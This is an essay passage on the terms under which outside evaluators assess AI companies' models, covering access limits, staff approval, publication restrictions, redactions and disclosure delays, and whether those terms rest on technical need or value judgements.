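OpenAI's limits on access are hard to explain by technical need alone. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (NPR, 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September. Transluce says its access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained to NPR that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of them seem able to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo Research, Apollo must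 involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators. But Anthropic has given outsiders much wider access, so a company can choose to do so.

Limits on scope have a better technical justification, since six people cannot investigate everything in four months. Choosing what to investigate is still a value judgement, because it determines which dangers the public will hear about. OpenAI's agreement with METR leaves some of this choice to the evaluators, who will study the company's largest reinforcement learning run (a form of training by reward) and set their own priorities within it.

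OpenAI must also approve Transluce's staff before they start. Screening for conflicts of interest protects the accuracy of the assessment, and security screening protects OpenAI's systems. But the power to approve staff would also let a company reject a competent critic. Transluce takes no payment for the pilot, so it has one less reason to please OpenAI.

Apollo Research may not publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the evaluators can establish it independently. One reason for this rule is that an employee may be mistaken. However, a second employee or a document could often correct the mistake just as well as a statement from OpenAI. The rule is much easier to defend because evaluators can establish a finding themselves and have the right to say that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

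Decisions about what to redact depend mostly on value judgements. Anthropic said it removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". It might want to avoid helping them because they are competitors or because faster progress could be dangerous. Both reasons are non-epistemic, since neither makes the assessment more accurate. Whether a passage would help a competitor is a factual question, but whether to withhold it from the public for that reason is a value judgement.

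Readers lost unusually much when this evidence was removed, because much of it, according to METR, had several plausible interpretations. Readers lose little by taking an honest evaluator's word for what clear evidence shows. But when experts could reasonably interpret the evidence differently, readers who cannot see it cannot tell whether they would have reached the same conclusion.

Delaying publication can have a technical purpose. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them, and its November agreements allow it to ask for delays. Suppose an evaluator finds a way to make a model give dangerous instructions, and engineers need 30 days to block it. Publishing at once would give attackers 30 days to use it. The repair time is a technical matter, but a delay would leave users unaware of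 the danger for a month, and someone has to decide which harm is worse. If the finding is only that the company's tests are poor, attackers may gain nothing from it, and a delay would mainly protect the company's reputation.

OpenAI also forbids Transluce to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although Transluce will examine at least one. This prevents the public from learning about such a model's faults while OpenAI may already be relying on the model. Transluce could clearly write the results down, because it will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

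Nyrup's retrospective disclosure works fairly well for all these terms, because people chose them deliberately and wrote them down. Anyone can read and criticise the rule that lets OpenAI withhold results about internal models, but outsiders cannot judge whether a particular result should have stayed secret without seeing it. The committee can see the result, and Transluce can appeal to the committee against a redaction, but the committee belongs to the foundation's own board. In the credit case, the Court of Justice gave the decision about secrecy to someone outside the company.
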